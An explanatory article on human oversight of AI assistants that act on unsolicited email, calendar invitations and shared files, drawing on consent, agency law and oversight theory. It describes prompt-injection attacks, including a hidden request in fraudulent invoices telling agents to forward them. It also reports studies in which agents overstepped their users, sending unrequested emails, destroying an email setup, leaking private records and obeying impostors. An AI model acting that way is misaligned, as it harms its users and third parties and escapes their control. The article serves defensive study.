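# Human oversight for AI agents that act on unsolicited email, invitations and shared files

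## How assistants come to act on messages their users never chose to give them

Human oversight of an AI agent consists of the ways people decide, check or reverse what the agent does on their behalf. Much of the difficulty in overseeing an office assistant that works through a mailbox, a calendar and a shared drive comes from content written by other people. Anyone who knows an email address can send it a message or an invitation, and the assistant may read and act on that item before its user has seen it. Such items are unsolicited inbound content, which is material that reaches the agent because someone else sent or shared it, without the user choosing to submit it.

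An agent (or assistant) here means a language model connected to tools that let it act as well as answer. The model only produces text. To send an email, it writes a structured request, known as a tool call, that names a tool and gives the recipient, subject and body. Ordinary software then carries out the request. Many tool calls only look something up. Others are consequential actions, which change something or disclose information, such as sending, sharing, deleting or paying.

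Suppose an office manager at a small firm has connected an assistant to her work account. A supplier writes that it has changed banks and gives new details for future payments. A stranger sends a calendar invitation with a note asking for a copy of a document before the meeting. A colleague shares a file of meeting notes that ends with a to-do list. She didn't ask for any of these, though all of them could be innocent.

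Bank details deserve the most suspicion. According to Dynamic Business' *The new phishing trick aimed at the AI reading your inbox*, Australia's national cyber security agency counts business email compromise among the most common threats to small businesses. In this fraud, criminals take over or imitate a supplier's or executive's account to redirect payments or change bank details. Small firms attract it because they often approve payments and account changes on the basis of trust and email, with no independent check.

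### From an arriving email to a changed record

Suppose the assistant handles the supplier's email from start to finish. It goes through five steps:

- **Trigger.** Some event starts the agent working. It may be the email's arrival, a scheduled check or a request from the user.
- **Reading.** The software fetches the email and places its text in the model's context, the running body of text from which the model works. The developer's standing instructions and the user's own requests sit in the same context.
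- **Planning.** The model writes out what to do next: find the supplier's record, compare the account numbers, update the record, confirm by reply.
- **Tool call.** The model requests the update, naming the record and the new account number.
- **Effect.** The software changes the record, and the firm's next payment goes to the new account.

The result of each tool call goes back into the model's context and the model plans again, so a single email can lead to several actions. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) described Google's Gemini assistants as working in roughly this way. A central model planned a series of tasks for the user's request and passed them to specialized agents, such as a calendar agent with tools that find free times and schedule invitations.

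Before any of this began, the office manager chose to connect the account, accepted a set of permissions and perhaps wrote some rules. She may notice the changed record afterwards. But she decides nothing between the trigger and the effect unless someone has built a stop into the software that carries out the tool calls.

### Three routes to the same inbox

In the most automatic arrangement, the arrival of a message starts the agent. The email service Mails.ai offers developers a version of this. Its help page, *Prompt-injection scanning on every inbound*, describes how each incoming email is scored for signs of an attack and then delivered to the customer's software, marked but not withheld. The customer's code determines what happens next. A person wrote that code, possibly months earlier, but nobody has to look at the email itself.

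With a scheduled check, the agent starts at set times rather than when an item arrives. It might run every half hour and work through whatever is new, as agents did in the *Agents of Chaos* study. The user chose the schedule and the general task, but not the items the agent acts on.

The route that is easiest to misjudge starts with the user's own request. When the office manager asks what meetings she has this week, the agent opens the stranger's invitation to answer her. The stranger wrote part of the material the agent uses, so the office manager has less control over the answer than it seems, even though she is at her desk and asked the question herself.

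| Route | What starts the agent | The user's last choice before the agent acts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | The item | Connecting the mailbox and granting tools | The supplier's email comes in overnight and the agent processes it |
| Scheduled check | A clock | Setting the timetable and the job | The agent finds the shared file on its hourly round |
| User's task | A request | Wording the request | She asks about her week and the agent opens the invitation |
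| Pasting into a chat | A request | Selecting the document and asking about it | She pastes in the supplier's email and asks whether it looks genuine |

Many people's sense of the risk still comes from the older habit of pasting documents into a plain chatbot. The user chooses the document, usually knows where it came from, and decides whether to use the reply. A pasted document can still mislead the model, but a chatbot without tools can only give a bad answer, which does no further harm unless the user acts on it. An inbox agent reads messages the user didn't choose and can act on them without her.

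Nassi and colleagues built this difference into their risk scores. An attack that needs no action from the user gets three points for ease, the highest mark. An attack gets two points if it depends on a frequent request, such as a question about recent emails or upcoming meetings, and one point if it depends on a rarer request, such as a question about recent documents. By this measure, an attack through the office manager's invitation is easier than one through her shared file, provided that her agent opens files only when she asks.

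### Why models mix instructions with content

A language model receives its instructions and the material it reads in the same form. Chat systems label which passages came from the developer, the user or a tool, and models are trained to give those labels weight, but this learned tendency can fail. Current models reject most of the hostile instructions in published tests, though nothing in their ordinary design forces them to. Nylas' *Prevent prompt injection in email agents*, a guide for developers, therefore overstates the problem when it says the model "can't tell the difference" between the data it should summarize and a command hidden inside that data.

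Indirect prompt injection is text in outside content that an agent treats as an instruction, against its user's wishes. Definitions in the research literature usually also require malicious intent. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) defines it as a malicious instruction planted in data, such as a retrieved document or a tool's response, rather than supplied by the user. Vendors use the terms differently. In *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools*, the email security company Sublime Security uses "direct" injection for emails that try to make an agent act, and "indirect" injection for emails that try to make a security filter pass them as safe.

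One approach tries to add the missing separation. The LLMON models receive outside material in a distinct block and are trained to read it without executing it. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, doubt that separation can be enough. They give the example of an email that asks for a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. The email contains no rogue command to strip out, and whether the request is legitimate depends on whether the department head did approve it. If an agent accepts such claims, it will accept forged approvals, but it can't ignore all outside claims without also ignoring genuine approvals. They therefore argue, informally, that no fixed policy can stop every attack of this kind without also blocking some legitimate requests.

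The supplier's email fits their argument closely. It could be two polite sentences and an account number, with nothing hidden in it, and still be a fraud. A phone call to the number already on file would settle the matter, and the model cannot replace that call by reading the email carefully.

### Two documented cases

Nassi and colleagues tested Gemini's web and mobile apps and Google Assistant, using their own accounts. They sent emails and calendar invitations, shared documents, and then asked the assistant everyday questions about their mail, meetings or files. They demonstrated 14 attack scenarios. In some of these, the assistant took actions the user had not requested, including deleting calendar events, leaking emails and meeting details, starting a video stream of the user, and opening the windows and switching on the boiler in a connected home.

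The researchers reported this to Google in February 2025. Google described the techniques as theoretical, though the researchers had recorded all 14 on working products. It also listed new defenses, including more user confirmations for sensitive actions and better detection of injected text. The researchers rated 73 percent of the threats they analyzed as high to critical risk, and judged that mitigations could reduce the risk to between very low and medium. The assistants ran on models that are now old, such as Gemini 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash, so the study is good evidence that an everyday question can lead an agent to a stranger's text, but poor evidence of how often the attacks would work today.

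The other case comes from criminals. On 22 October 2026 Sublime Security observed an invoice fraud campaign with an added request for AI agents, and on 26 October it published its report, *Invoice fraud campaign adds prompt injection aimed at email AI agents*. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes the emails, which went mostly to financial controllers. They carried cybersecurity invoices for around $88,000, appeared to come from the target company's chief executive or co-founder, and offered a 10 percent discount that would soon expire. They also contained a request, hidden from the controller, for any agent reading the mailbox to forward the email and its attached invoice to an address that looked like the company's accounts payable department.

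The attackers wanted a single routine office task done. Trent points out that placing a false invoice in a payment queue could be enough, because the next person expects to find invoices there. When Sublime tested the message on several models, some did not mention the hidden request, some included it in their summary, and some identified it and recommended reporting the email. Trent describes an attempt and these tests but does not name any company that lost money.

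The campaign looks like an early example of its kind. Scholten and Filar (2026) wrote for Sublime in June, in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection*, that almost all the injection they saw in real email targeted security tools. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* that by October the security firm Barracuda had also found phishing emails designed to manipulate both people and their AI assistants. All of these firms sell email protection, so their view of the trend deserves some caution, but their samples are still the closest thing to field evidence.

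### How often current models go wrong

In tests from the second half of 2026, attack success rates ranged from zero to more than 25 percent, depending on the model and the test. Anthropic's models were at the low end. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, citing Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, reported no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios and a 2.0 percent success rate after 15 attempts in a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan. The previous model had scored 5.5 percent on the broader test. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 resisted attacks typed directly into the chat, but TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported higher failure rates when attacks came through tools and outside content, as they would for an inbox agent.

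Other products do worse. In *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026), attackers' text fully diverted a DeepSeek agent in 5.6 percent of 14,560 runs. A second scoring method put full diversions at 5.3 percent, but partial diversions at 7.3 percent rather than 2.0 percent. In *INFUSE* (2026), an October benchmark that includes some older models, an average of 19.6 percent of attacks succeeded. Larger models were not reliably more resistant in that benchmark. Attacks succeeded in 26.3 percent of runs against GPT-5 and 8.4 percent against the much smaller GPT-5-Nano.

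The October tests in *I-HITL* (2026) gave agents email access and real stakes. Attacks that removed a spending cap or stole login credentials each worked at least once against seven of ten models, and an account takeover worked against five. No attack worked against the Claude models. After hearing of the spending-cap result, the payments company Circle added a warning to its documentation against giving agents email access.

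The choice of model matters a lot, and an office manager may not know which one her assistant runs on. Even when the success rate is low, the risk grows with each hostile message. If ten messages each had an independent 5.6 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one succeeding would be about 44 percent.

A larger problem is that most tests use a fixed set of attacks. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested an email assistant that fell for under 1 percent of fixed attacks. When they let an automated attacker keep revising its messages until the requested action seemed appropriate in context, the attacks succeeded 96.7 percent of the time. For now, few fraudsters will take that much trouble over one small firm, but the low figure depended on the attacker not adapting. Sublime Security says nobody can currently prevent injection completely.

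### Trouble without an attacker

The colleague's to-do list could cause problems even if nobody meant any harm. Suppose the meeting notes end with "cancel the old cleaning contract" and "send the new price list to all clients," tasks assigned to somebody else. The office manager asks her assistant to go through the notes, wanting a summary, and it cancels the contract. This is overreach, an action beyond what the user asked for, whether or not an attacker is involved.

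Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave an assistant with a send-email tool thousands of realistic business emails and a user request only to summarize them. Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model from Meta, still sent a reply in 49.8 percent of cases where the email was harmless. The figure rose only to 54.0 percent when the email falsely claimed that the assistant had prior authorization, so most of the unrequested replies did not depend on deception. The replies were partly excusable because the model's general instructions permitted action where appropriate and some of the harmless emails mentioned that an automated reply would be fine. Newer models may well do better.

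They also found that when one message contained several requests, authorization for one carried over to another in up to 65 percent of cases. An office manager who tells her assistant to confirm a supplier's delivery date could find that it has also accepted the new bank details from the same email.

In one test, training a model to resist injected instructions made it more likely to reply to harmless emails when the user wanted only a summary. SecAlign, a version of Llama trained this way, replied to 85.1 percent of them, more than the original Llama model did. Yet on a separate set of 4,300 injection attempts written by people, neither model sent any emails.

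## What the user has agreed to, and who else can give instructions

People use "consent" to mean permission to use an account, a general instruction to handle some kind of work, or agreement to a specific action. An office manager may give all three in one week without noticing the difference. If an assistant cancels a cleaning contract when its user wanted a summary, it has permission to use her account, but she never agreed to the cancellation.

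| What she does | Example | What it settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants access to an account | Clicks "Allow access to mail" | What the assistant is able to reach | What it should do there |
| Delegates a kind of work | "Handle routine meeting changes" | Which actions she wants without further questions | Whether a given request counts as routine |
| Approves one action | Says yes to a reply she has read | That reply, as she saw it | Every other action, including the next reply like it |

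Access determines what the software will carry out, but it is weak evidence of what the user has delegated or approved, because those depend on what she wants. Access also tends to be wider than the work requires. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, note that developers often give agents unrestricted access to data and tools, including some that the user's request doesn't need.

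### What a click on "Allow access to mail" is worth

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, valid consent in medical ethics must be informed, voluntary and given by someone with the capacity to decide, and a person consents to someone else's doing something "under a certain description." A patient who agrees to an examination has not agreed to an operation. Similarly, an office manager who connects her mailbox to an agent to get summaries has agreed to let it read her email, but not to let it send any.

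The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has a similar list. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, sets it out in a short guide, *Consent under GDPR* (2026). Consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. These rules concern the processing of personal data, for which consent is only one of several lawful grounds. They don't settle whether an assistant may answer a client, but they are a good test of how much a click can show about what the user agreed to.

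The user's click is unambiguous because it is a deliberate act, but the consent it gives is less well informed. Wu and colleagues point out that permission at installation assumes everyone knows in advance what an application will need, whereas an agent's needs often emerge while it works. A consent screen can't list the strangers whose messages the assistant will read next month, but it could tell the user that strangers' messages may affect what the assistant does. One legal standard for medical consent requires doctors to disclose whatever a reasonable patient would find pertinent, and by that standard the screen should include this fact. Disclosure may not be enough, because many patients misunderstand risks even when someone explains them plainly.

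The bigger problem is that consent must be specific. The EDPB wants separate consents for separate purposes and rejects vague purposes such as "improving user experience." A single permission to read, send and delete mail would not meet that standard. The board also says that if a photo-editing app asks for location data it doesn't need, users who refuse should still be able to edit photos. By analogy, an assistant that only summarizes mail shouldn't require permission to send it.

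If her firm told her to connect the account, she may not have consented freely. The EDPB treats the imbalance between employer and employee as a reason to doubt consent, and here her click mostly shows that she followed an instruction. The firm may have other lawful grounds for the processing, but it shouldn't rely on her consent. She may also lack the authority to approve some of the assistant's actions. She can decide about her own diary, but a change to a supplier's bank details may be the finance director's decision.

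Revoking access is usually easy, provided that disconnecting the account takes no more effort than connecting it did. But revocation only prevents future actions, and can't undo emails the assistant has already sent.

A user's click to grant access is good evidence that she wanted the assistant to be able to read her mail, but almost no evidence that she wanted any particular message sent.

### Why a request is a reason to act and not a permission

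Agency law deals with people who act for others. It involves a principal, who wants something done; an agent, who does it; and a third party, with whom the agent deals. For an inbox assistant, these would be the office manager or her firm, the assistant, and the supplier. Desai and Riedl (2025), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, warn that this is only an analogy, because software is not a legal agent and treating it as one could let companies escape responsibility. They cite Air Canada, whose chatbot wrongly told a customer that a discount was available. A Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that it wasn't liable for the chatbot's information.

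The analogy is useful because the law defines precisely where permission comes from. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an influential summary of American law, defines actual authority by what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants, based on what the principal has conveyed to the agent. This leaves room for judgment. In Desai and Riedl's example, a boss tells an assistant to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant pays $150 for a courier, although services with slower-sounding names charge $100 and $75. The assistant probably had authority to do so, because the boss stressed urgency and didn't say how to send the document.

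Software may not have beliefs in the relevant sense, so the practical test is what a careful human assistant with the same instructions could have believed the user had agreed to. "Confirm my Thursday meetings" plausibly covers replying to each attendee, but it doesn't cover sending a document that one of them has asked for.

Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2025) explains that actual and apparent authority both require a reasonable belief that can be traced to something the principal said or did. The belief must be the agent's for actual authority and the third party's for apparent authority. Some other legal systems call apparent authority "ostensible authority", as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) does.

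Suppose the assistant writes from the office manager's address, with her signature, and accepts a supplier's new payment terms without her authorization. The supplier may still reasonably believe that she agreed, because her firm let the assistant write in her name. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, say that the principal is responsible for managing such appearances and so bears the risk. Under the Restatement, apparent authority lasts until the third party can no longer reasonably believe in it, which may be some time after the assistant is disconnected. A firm that withdraws an assistant from a task should therefore tell the people who dealt with the assistant. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes credentials that would let outsiders check what an agent is authorized to do, but cautions that nobody yet knows how courts will adapt these doctrines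 to AI.

The same rule helps in assessing incoming claims, such as the claim in the email that the department head has approved a refund. *4.6 Apparent Agency*, a model jury instruction from the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, states that apparent agency can "never arise solely from the acts of the alleged agent." The sender's claim to speak for the department head is therefore not enough without some statement or action by the department head.

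A sender's request can still be a good reason to act. The supplier's email is a good reason to look up the record and telephone the supplier, and to update the account if the call confirms the change. But permission to update it has to come from the firm. Other people can also give the assistant instructions if the office manager has named them. The Restatement requires agents to follow lawful instructions from the principal and from "persons designated by the principal." The office manager might designate her deputy for diary matters, for example. People are not designated just because they appear in her address book or in the copy line of an email.

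### An agent that asked the wrong person

Real agents have trouble keeping these roles apart. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave a set of agents their own email accounts, chat channels, file storage and control of a virtual computer. Each agent had an owner, who configured it and could change its permissions. Over two weeks in February 2026, twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents and tried to make them fail.

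In the first case, a researcher who did not own the agent gave it a made-up password to keep secret. The agent later let slip that the secret existed, and she asked it to delete the email containing the password. It had no tool for deleting emails, so after some back and forth it offered to reset its whole email setup, which it called the "nuclear" option. She approved, then approved again when the agent asked her to confirm. The agent ran the reset, lost its access to mail, and reported that the secret was gone. But the owner could still see the email on the provider's website, and he had to reinstall the agent's mail software by hand.

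The agent recognized that the deletion was a drastic step, asked before taking it and waited for an answer, which mostly looks like good practice. But the answer came from the person who wanted the deletion, and the person who would bear the damage knew nothing about it. A more cautious model might have asked the owner, but it is more dependable to put the check in ordinary software, which can accept confirmation only from the owner's login.

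Other cases had the same pattern without any confirmation. Agents carried out most requests from people who weren't their owners, as long as the requests didn't look harmful. One agent gave a researcher a list of 124 email records, most of them unrelated to him, and then the text of nine emails that had nothing to do with him. Another refused to reveal a Social Security number when asked for it directly, but passed on the entire email that contained it, along with bank and medical details. In some tests the agents did refuse, such as when they were asked to forge a sender's address or alter stored emails.

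Shapira and colleagues attribute the failures partly to the agents' lack of a "stakeholder model," a stable representation of whom the agent serves, whom else it deals with and what it owes each of them. Without one, the agents tended to satisfy whoever was speaking most urgently, recently or forcefully.

The researchers were looking for examples of failure, so they give no failure rates. They also gave the agents far more control over their computers than an office assistant needs, and ignored the software's advice to keep untrusted people away from the agents' communication channels. That last objection is weaker for an inbox, since anyone can write to an email address. A better objection is that the models are now old. Most of the agents, including the one that reset its email, ran on Kimi K2.5, and the others ran on Claude Opus 4.6.

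### Harder cases

Suppose a client emails an office manager asking to move Tuesday's meeting to Thursday. If the manager has told her AI assistant to handle routine meeting changes, it can act on the client's request because she has already given permission. If she only asked it to summarize her mail, it should report the request. The decision is harder if Thursday works only if the assistant cancels someone else's appointment, or if the client wants to know why Thursday morning is unavailable. Permission to arrange times doesn't obviously include canceling other people's appointments or sharing details of the manager's schedule.

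Models often interpret such permissions too broadly. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian built 300 scenarios in which a user delegated some kind of work and the person the model was dealing with then asked for something outside it. Three models carried out 29.9 to 36.2 percent of these requests when there were no earlier exchanges. After one to ten ordinary requests had shown what the delegation was for, the rate fell to 7.0 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only to about 24 percent for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4.

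Stating a limit helped more. GPT-5.2 had carried permission over from one request to another in the same message 65 percent of the time. GPT-5.4 made the same mistake 34 percent of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 6 percent. When the user added that messages to outsiders needed her sign-off, GPT-5.2's rate fell to 12 percent and the other two models stopped making the mistake entirely. A sentence about what a delegation excludes takes little effort to write, and the user can turn it into a standing rule that the software enforces.

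Now suppose that her manager is travelling and writes from a personal address to ask for the staff contact list. He has the authority to ask for it, but the message doesn't establish that he wrote it. An agent can make the mistake of trusting an impostor or of shutting out the real person, and *Agents of Chaos* illustrates both. One agent accepted a stranger who was using its owner's display name in a new private channel, and followed his instructions to delete its stored memory and hand over administrative control. In another test, a researcher emailed two agents, claimed to be their owner, and said that an impostor had taken over his accounts. The agents were right to refuse, but they checked the story by sending a question to the account that the email described as stolen. They also dismissed every other proof he offered, so a real owner in that position would have had no way to regain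 access.

The office manager should decide beforehand how to check such requests, for example by calling the manager's usual number. The assistant can find the list and prepare a reply in the meantime. The wait will sometimes annoy a genuine manager, which seems justified for a staff contact list but wouldn't be for a question about when the office closes.

"Do what the email says" is a harder case because the user has given an instruction. How far it goes depends on what she knew. If she has read the email and it asks for three ordinary things, she has adopted those three requests as her own. If she hasn't read it, she has let the sender decide what she is agreeing to. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that bioethicists usually disapprove of general consent to whatever a physician thinks appropriate, even though a physician owes the patient a duty of care, which the sender of an email may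 not owe the user. The Restatement also treats consent more strictly than everyday speech does. A principal's consent excuses conduct that would otherwise breach the agent's duties only if it covers a specific act, or a specified type of act to be expected in the ordinary course of the work, and the agent has first disclosed the material facts.

The assistant should list the actions it thinks the email requires and get the user's approval for the consequential ones. Text hidden from her, like the request in the invoice campaign that Sublime Security observed, is not part of her instruction, even if she read every visible word. Deciding to trust a particular item in this way is endorsement, and it covers the item as it was when she saw it.

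That limit matters most for shared files. An office manager's to-do list might contain four entries of her own, one by her deputy and one by a stranger who had the link. If she tells her assistant to "work through my list", that covers her own entries and perhaps her deputy's. Owning the file doesn't make the stranger's entry her instruction. If the assistant can see who wrote each entry, it can use that to decide which ones to act on. Otherwise, it should treat consequential entries as proposals and ask her about them.

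Shapira and colleagues ran a test close to this one. A researcher persuaded an agent to write a document of rules with him, which he could still edit afterward. After he changed the document, the agent removed people from a chat server and sent emails meant to make another agent shut down. It refused about half the time at first, but eventually complied in every case. Nobody with authority over the agent had agreed to the later edits, whatever standing the original document had.

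### Predicting what the user would allow

Asking the office manager about every doubtful case would take up much of the time the assistant is supposed to save. A model could predict her answer instead. Wu and colleagues asked 205 people in the United States whether an imagined assistant could share their data with various tools. Participants could answer "always share," "yes, but ask me next time," "no, but ask me next time" or "never share." The researchers then built a model that predicted a person's decisions from that person's other answers, some personal details and the answers of similar participants.

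It was right 85.1 percent of the time. It wrongly predicted permission in 15.2 percent of the cases in which people had refused. Its confident predictions were right 94.4 percent of the time, but they covered only 25.9 percent of cases.

These figures are less impressive than they sound. Of the study's 7,563 decisions, 5,244 were grants, so a program that always guessed "yes" would have been right 69 percent of the time. Without any of a person's own answers to learn from, the model scored 66.9 percent, although it did identify most of the refusals.

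The test also left out all "ask me next time" answers. On average, participants chose "always share" 33.8 percent of the time and "never share" 10.7 percent, so in more than half of their answers they wanted to be asked again. In those cases, the correct prediction is that the person wants to be asked.

The recorded answers also did not always match what people would want on reflection. When the imagined assistant presented unnecessary data as necessary and participants believed it, they shared the data 78.2 percent of the time. A model that learns from such answers will also learn these mistakes.

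Even a perfect prediction that the office manager would agree is not her agreement. It is evidence about her wishes, and it can help the assistant decide which questions to ask her first. Medical ethics has a related idea, presumed consent, which doctors invoke when a patient is unconscious and nobody can find out what the patient wants. Critics call it a fiction if it means that the patient actually agreed, but it is easier to defend as a guess that the patient would have agreed. Unlike those doctors, the assistant can usually reach the office manager on her phone and ask.

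Agency law gives prediction a somewhat larger role, since a human agent may act on a reasonable belief about what the principal wants, provided it accords with what the principal has conveyed. A prediction based on the principal's own past decisions about the same kind of request comes close to meeting this condition. The model in the study used such decisions, but it also used what similar people chose, which does not come close.

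The best argument for prediction is that she could agree to the predictor itself, telling it to decide for her unless she says otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes waivers of this sort as fairly easy to accept as long as the person can take them back. The predictor's authority would then come from her agreement to use it, which has to be informed and specific like any other. She would need to know roughly how often it gets refusals wrong, and to say what it may decide. A 15 percent error rate might be tolerable for sharing her meeting times with a booking tool, but accepting it for bank details would be reckless. Wu and colleagues tested only data sharing in imagined situations, with no payments or deletions. They call their model a proof of concept and expect that users may have to stay involved.

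### People who never agreed to an assistant

The supplier, the stranger and the colleague did not agree to have an AI system read their messages, and neither did the people mentioned in them. The office manager can't consent for them. People who write to a business expect that a secretary or a spam filter may handle the message, and where such a convention exists, silence can amount to tacit consent. There is probably no such convention yet for software that reads a message, stores information from it and acts on it.

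In Europe, a firm would have a weak case for treating an email as the sender's consent to data processing, because the EDPB says that silence and inactivity don't count as consent. The European Commission likewise asks for a positive act and a clear statement of all the reasons for the processing. Without consent, the firm needs another lawful ground, which it may well have. The EDPB lists health data among the sensitive cases that call for explicit consent. An employee's email about their illness would contain such data, and so would a colleague's email about it. The EDPB's guide doesn't discuss inbox assistants.

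The closest US case about email was brought against Google. Claims Journal (2025) reported a complaint that Google had switched on Gemini by default in Gmail, Chat and Meet that October without users' consent, and that users had to search through privacy settings to turn it off. In July 2026 a federal judge dismissed the case, which Law360 lists as *Thele v. Google LLC*. According to Reuters' *Google defeats consumer lawsuit over Gemini data tracking claims* (2026), the judge found that the two plaintiffs had not shown that Gemini harmed them. MLex's *Claims against Google over Gemini AI privacy dismissed by US judge* (2026) adds that they may amend their complaint. Because the judge dismissed the case for lack of injury, the ruling does little to settle whether a default setting can count as consent. The plaintiffs were Google's own users, so the case was not about outsiders who write to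 them.

Outsiders have sued over phone calls, with mixed results. Duane Morris' *Northern District of California Allows CIPA Claims Against AI Pizza Ordering Assistant* (2025) describes an August 2025 ruling that let a customer's claims under California privacy law go forward. She alleged that a restaurant's AI phone service had recorded her name, address and card details without her knowledge or consent. The judge used a "capability" test, which depends on whether the AI company could use the calls for its own purposes, whether or not it did. If courts apply that test to email, a vendor's right to train on customers' messages could matter a good deal.

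In January 2026 a federal court in Illinois reached the opposite conclusion in a case about AI transcription of calls to dental clinics. The complaint relied only on the federal Wiretap Act and made no claim under state law (Holland & Knight, 2026). Neither case involved a person whose email somebody else's agent had read, and American law remains unsettled for people in that position.

Even where an assistant may lawfully read information, that doesn't settle whether it may pass the information on. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian borrow the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, contextual integrity, which judges a flow of information by the norms of the setting it came from. Those norms cover who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind of information it is, and on what terms people share it. For example, a supplier who sends account details to a customer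 expects the customer's staff to use them for payments. An assistant respects that norm if it files the details for that purpose, but breaks it if it includes them in a reply to a stranger, even if the office manager clicked yes.

An agent in *Agents of Chaos* published an account of its first week that named six researchers without their consent. When one researcher objected, the agent apologized and removed the names from its stored memory, but the post was already public. Anyone reviewing an assistant's outgoing messages should therefore check whose information they contain, as well as whether the user wants them sent.

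## What makes human oversight meaningful

An assistant with permission to do a kind of work can still misjudge a particular email, so someone has to be able to catch the mistake. Laws and company policies often require "meaningful" or "effective" human oversight without defining either word. Researchers in philosophy, psychology and law have tried to define them, and they agree that just putting a person in the process is not enough.

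### What an overseer needs

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues treat reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight. They hold that an overseer is effective if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

Suppose the assistant asks the office manager to approve new bank details for a supplier. She has causal power if clicking "no" stops the change. She has epistemic access if she knows enough about her situation, including what the assistant is about to do, what could go wrong and what her answer will cause. She has self-control if she can decide on a course of action and follow it through, which she may be unable to do if she is exhausted or so bored that her mind wanders. Her intentions are fitting if she wants to prevent a bad payment, not just to clear the queue.

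Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for controls that give an overseer only the appearance of power, such as a stop button that doesn't work. Time pressure can have a similar effect, since an override available for a split second is useless to someone who needs a minute to read. Sterz and colleagues also warn about conflicting roles. An office manager whose boss judges her on how quickly she pays suppliers has a reason to approve the new payment details without phoning anyone.

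On this account, the first three conditions are also the conditions for moral responsibility. If a firm puts someone in charge of approvals but doesn't let her see what she is approving, she can't oversee effectively and it wouldn't be fair to blame her. People seem to sense this. In an experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), overseers who had no meaningful choice felt that they knew less and had less to do with a drone crash than overseers who had a meaningful choice.

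Sterz and colleagues deliberately don't specify how much knowledge or power is enough, because overseeing a calendar change requires less than overseeing a payment. Their account can help identify what an arrangement lacks, but because it is a definition, it can't show that any real arrangement works.

### Control without watching every action

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, which grew out of the debate about autonomous weapons, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) argue that a person can be "in the loop" and still control nothing that matters, for example if their job is to press a button whenever a light comes on. They propose two necessary conditions for meaningful control, tracking and tracing.

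Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and facts. The test is what it would have done if those had been different. One of their examples is an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was detecting snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. It gave correct answers until someone showed it a husky in the snow. An assistant that updates bank details whenever an email looks professional would have the same defect. It would usually be right, since most such emails are genuine, but it would be responding to the email's appearance rather than to whether the supplier had changed banks.

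Tracing requires at least one person who designs or uses the system and can understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them to account for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how this can fail when different people hold the two kinds of understanding. Programmers may know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The same could easily happen between a software vendor and an office manager.

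Neither condition requires the person to act close to when the effect happens. A standing rule that the office manager wrote in January can therefore be a form of control over what her assistant does in June, as long as the assistant's behavior depends on the rule.

Baum, Kiener and colleagues develop this idea for agents in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), using the example of a research-group leader whose agent handles dozens of messages an hour. Approving each action would defeat the purpose of having the agent, and reviewing weekly totals would miss too much. They propose that she write down in advance what the agent is for, what it may do, what it should weigh when the rules don't cover a case, and when it must hand a decision back to her. She would then inspect what the agent did and revise the document.

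Their best argument is that reviewing an agent's decisions one at a time can miss a bad pattern. Suppose the agent declines a series of meetings, each for a good reason, and over a week most of the people it turns away are students who need supervision. The leader would object to the pattern, even though she might have approved each refusal.

The proposal depends on software that can hold an agent to such a document. Baum and colleagues leave open whether current systems can do this, and say that if not, firms should postpone high-risk uses.

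*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) goes further and says people cannot approve each action of an agent that works through long tasks. That seems too strong for an inbox, where only consequential actions need approval. A small firm, for example, may change a supplier's bank details only a few times a year. The same work recommends matching oversight to the stakes, with a person approving actions above a certain value, which is more useful advice for an office.

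### What Article 14 requires, and of whom

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act says that people must be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively while the systems are in use. Providers, the companies that supply the systems, must enable overseers to do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for unexpected behavior
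- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough checking
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system safely

Much of the law's list matches the four conditions, though it hardly addresses fitting intentions. Sterz and colleagues also noticed that the list never mentions the system's input. This omission is serious for an inbox assistant because the stranger's text arrives as input. An overseer could fully understand the proposed reply without knowing that a stranger's invitation had prompted it.

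No firm has to comply with Article 14 yet. It was due to apply to many high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but according to the National Law Review, an amendment that entered into force on 27 July moved the date to 2 December 2027. The new date covers stand-alone systems in listed areas such as employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. For AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, the date is 2 August 2028.

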